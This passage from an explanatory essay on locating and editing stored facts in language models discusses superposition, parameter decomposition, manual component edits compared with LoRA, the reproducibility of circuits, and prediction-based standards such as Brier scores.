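Guo and colleagues needed only to know which layers did the lookup, so the project was useful to them even without an explanation of the neurons. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanisms of fact storage as still unclear. They construct MLPs that store a given set of facts, instead of studying how trained ones do it. Since the designer of such a network knows how it stores each fact, it could be used to test localisation methods, though a method that passed might still fail on a trained network.

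### Why a fact may have no weights of its own

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the natural parts of a network. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and studies that edit or intervene on individual layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit.

A matrix with four weights shows how facts can share them. Let the key (0.6, 0.8) stand for one subject and (0.8, −0.6) for another, and let their values be (1, 1) and (1, −1). The matrix that stores both pairs is the sum of one rank-one matrix for each:

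[0.6 0.8; 0.6 0.8] + [0.8 −0.6; −0.8 0.6] = [1.4 0.2; −0.2 1.4]

Both facts contribute to each of the four weights in the sum. Setting the 0.2 weight to zero changes the first subject's output from (1, 1) to (0.84, 1) and the second's from (1, −1) to (1.12, −1). No set of individual weights belongs to only one fact, although the matrix stores both perfectly.

The two facts are still separable as directions because their keys are at right angles. A third key in two dimensions must overlap with at least one of the others, so storing a value for it would interfere with what the matrix already stores. Despite this interference, networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The interference does little harm if few features are active at once and nonlinear functions suppress the small unwanted signals.

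Superposition makes it harder to say exactly which weights store a fact. We can still say what removing a certain direction would do, but the removal would also affect other facts, and how much depends on the overlap. The tests on Pythia also suggest that several layers may build up an answer in steps, so that no single matrix contains the fact in a recognisable form.

### Splitting the weights into components

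Parameter decomposition tries to recover the separate parts from the sum. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + a small remainder

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a component as a mechanism that reads the direction v from its input and writes the direction u to its output. ROME's update has the same form. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

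Many sums give the same matrix, so the method needs further conditions to choose one. The components should be simple, and few should matter for any given token. A second network, trained alongside them, gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. The researchers then multiply each component by a number between g and 1 and check that the model's predictions stay the same. This leaves a component unchanged if g = 1 and allows it to be weakened by any amount if g = 0. Trying every combination of multipliers is impossible, so the training uses random combinations and also searches for those that change the predictions most.

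Removing all the unimportant components at once is an easier test, but it can mislead. If one component adds 5 points to "Paris" and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the answer. An edit may create such a pair by leaving the old signal in place and adding an opposing one. A decomposition that meets the stricter condition would have to count both components as important.

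Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, less than a twentieth of the size of GPT-2 XL. They found about 10,000 components in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at any one token. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to opening brackets.

The decomposition is imperfect. When the researchers weakened the unimportant components at random, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after about 27 per cent of its training computation. A longer search for harmful combinations found some that wrecked the output. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of predictions differ, rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320. Some components also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

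#### An edit by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues found six components in one MLP matrix that respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. To make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, they edited one of the six, replacing the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o".

They compared this manual edit with LoRA, trained to produce the same change and leave the surrounding text alone. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers acknowledge picking a favourable task and call the investigation very preliminary.

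Unlike ROME, the manual edit removes what the component used to write. But the edit left the other five emoticon components unchanged, so the model may still have produced its old completions internally, with the stronger new signal outweighing them. Checking this would require the recovery tests that researchers use on edited facts. An emoticon also follows a general habit of the model, whereas a fact about one landmark may not have its own component.

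Editing a fact may not require decomposing the whole model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the components that process a chosen set of texts, which takes much less computation. Someone editing a fact about the Space Needle could choose prompts about it, but would still have to check which facts about other landmarks depend on the same components.

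### Whether an explanation survives a repeat

A claim about where a fact is stored is of little use if a second attempt finds the fact somewhere else. Results often depend on choices unrelated to the fact. When Benz and colleagues reworded a prompt, causal traces moved to other layers. Barez and colleagues' list of failure modes for sparse autoencoders includes features that change with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

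The circuits that Bushnaq and colleagues describe also depend on the method used to find them. In their model, 14 components were enough to predict the closing angle bracket after "< u , v" when they switched off everything else completely. The same 14 failed entirely when a search could choose how much of each remaining component to leave on. For a similar prediction earlier in the same text, a circuit that had to withstand such a search needed 162 components. Removing two of the 14 components from the full model lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046, so the small circuit does contain parts that matter, but it doesn't include everything the model uses.

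Anyone who claims to have found the circuit for a fact should repeat the search with different seeds, a fresh sample of prompts and another method of switching off components, and report how much the results overlap. If two samples of prompts about the same fact lead to circuits that share only half their components, someone editing the model has no good reason to choose one circuit over the other.

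### A standard that an account could fail

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Achieving a practical goal is too lenient a test of where a fact is stored, because an edit can succeed at a place that had nothing to do with the old fact. Prediction is a better test if researchers write down their predictions before editing and compare them with those of a method that uses no information about location.

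| What the account should predict for each fact | How to test it | What it has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| At which places an edit will work | Edit the fact at several places, with equal effort at each | One fixed layer for all facts, and random places |
| What else the edit will change | Ask about similar subjects and about other properties of the same subject | The editor's average rate of side effects |
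| When the old answer will return | Add text before the subject, rephrase it, or retrain the model on other facts | The editor's average rate of return |
| A kind of failure that nobody has yet observed | Construct the predicted case and edit it | A guess based on known benchmark failures |

Averages are a harder baseline than they look. Suppose that 95 per cent of edits succeed at a fixed layer. Someone who knows nothing about the model can predict success every time and be right in 95 per cent of cases. A fairer measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Predicting 0.95 for every fact gives

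0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

Suppose an account correctly sorts the facts into 90 per cent that have a 0.99 chance of success and 10 per cent that have a 0.59 chance. The overall success rate is still 95 per cent, but the score falls to about 0.033. Lower is better, and the score improves because the account correctly identifies which facts will be difficult.

An account could do well on parts of the table without showing where a fact is stored. For example, Yan and colleagues' measure of similarity between keys helps to predict side effects, but it comes from the formula for the edit and would work the same way if the matrix had never stored the old fact. A claim about storage needs at least one prediction that depends on where the old fact was stored. The most direct is that damaging the named weights will make the fact unrecoverable, even after retraining on other facts, while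 damaging the same number of other weights in the same layers will not. If the model has backup copies of the fact, the account should name those as well.

An account of where a fact is stored should also improve edits. If fine-tuning the whole model on the same text works equally well, the location may still be scientifically interesting, but knowing it isn't necessary for editing.

### Which other beliefs should change

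Even a complete account of a model's mechanisms would not settle what an edit ought to change. With such an account, we could predict that a model edited to make Rome the capital of Canada will still output that Rome is the capital of Italy. Whether that is a failure depends on what the editor meant. The editor might have meant that Canada had moved its government abroad, or that there was a second Rome in Ontario.

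Benchmark designers have to decide which other answers should change after an edit, and some of their decisions are debatable. Niu and colleagues cite a test in which an edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard. To pass, the model must then say that he studied in Boston rather than Dublin. But Harvard's main campus is in Cambridge, a separate city, so a model that answered "Cambridge" would fail even though its answer follows from the edit.

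Logic doesn't determine which statement to give up when an edit creates a conflict, either. Suppose a model encodes that Humphrey lived in Dublin as a student and that students live near their university. Adding that he went to Harvard makes these statements inconsistent. Probability theory can weigh them only if someone specifies how reliable each one is, and a fact triple doesn't include that information.

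A triple also leaves out whether the edit corrects a mistake or records a change in the world. If a country elects a new president, the model should keep its facts about the old one's time in office. If the model had the wrong person all along, those facts should change too. Both edits can replace the same object in the same triple, so the editor has to state the intended consequences separately, as Slocum and colleagues did when they wrote several paragraphs about an imaginary world before training a model on it.
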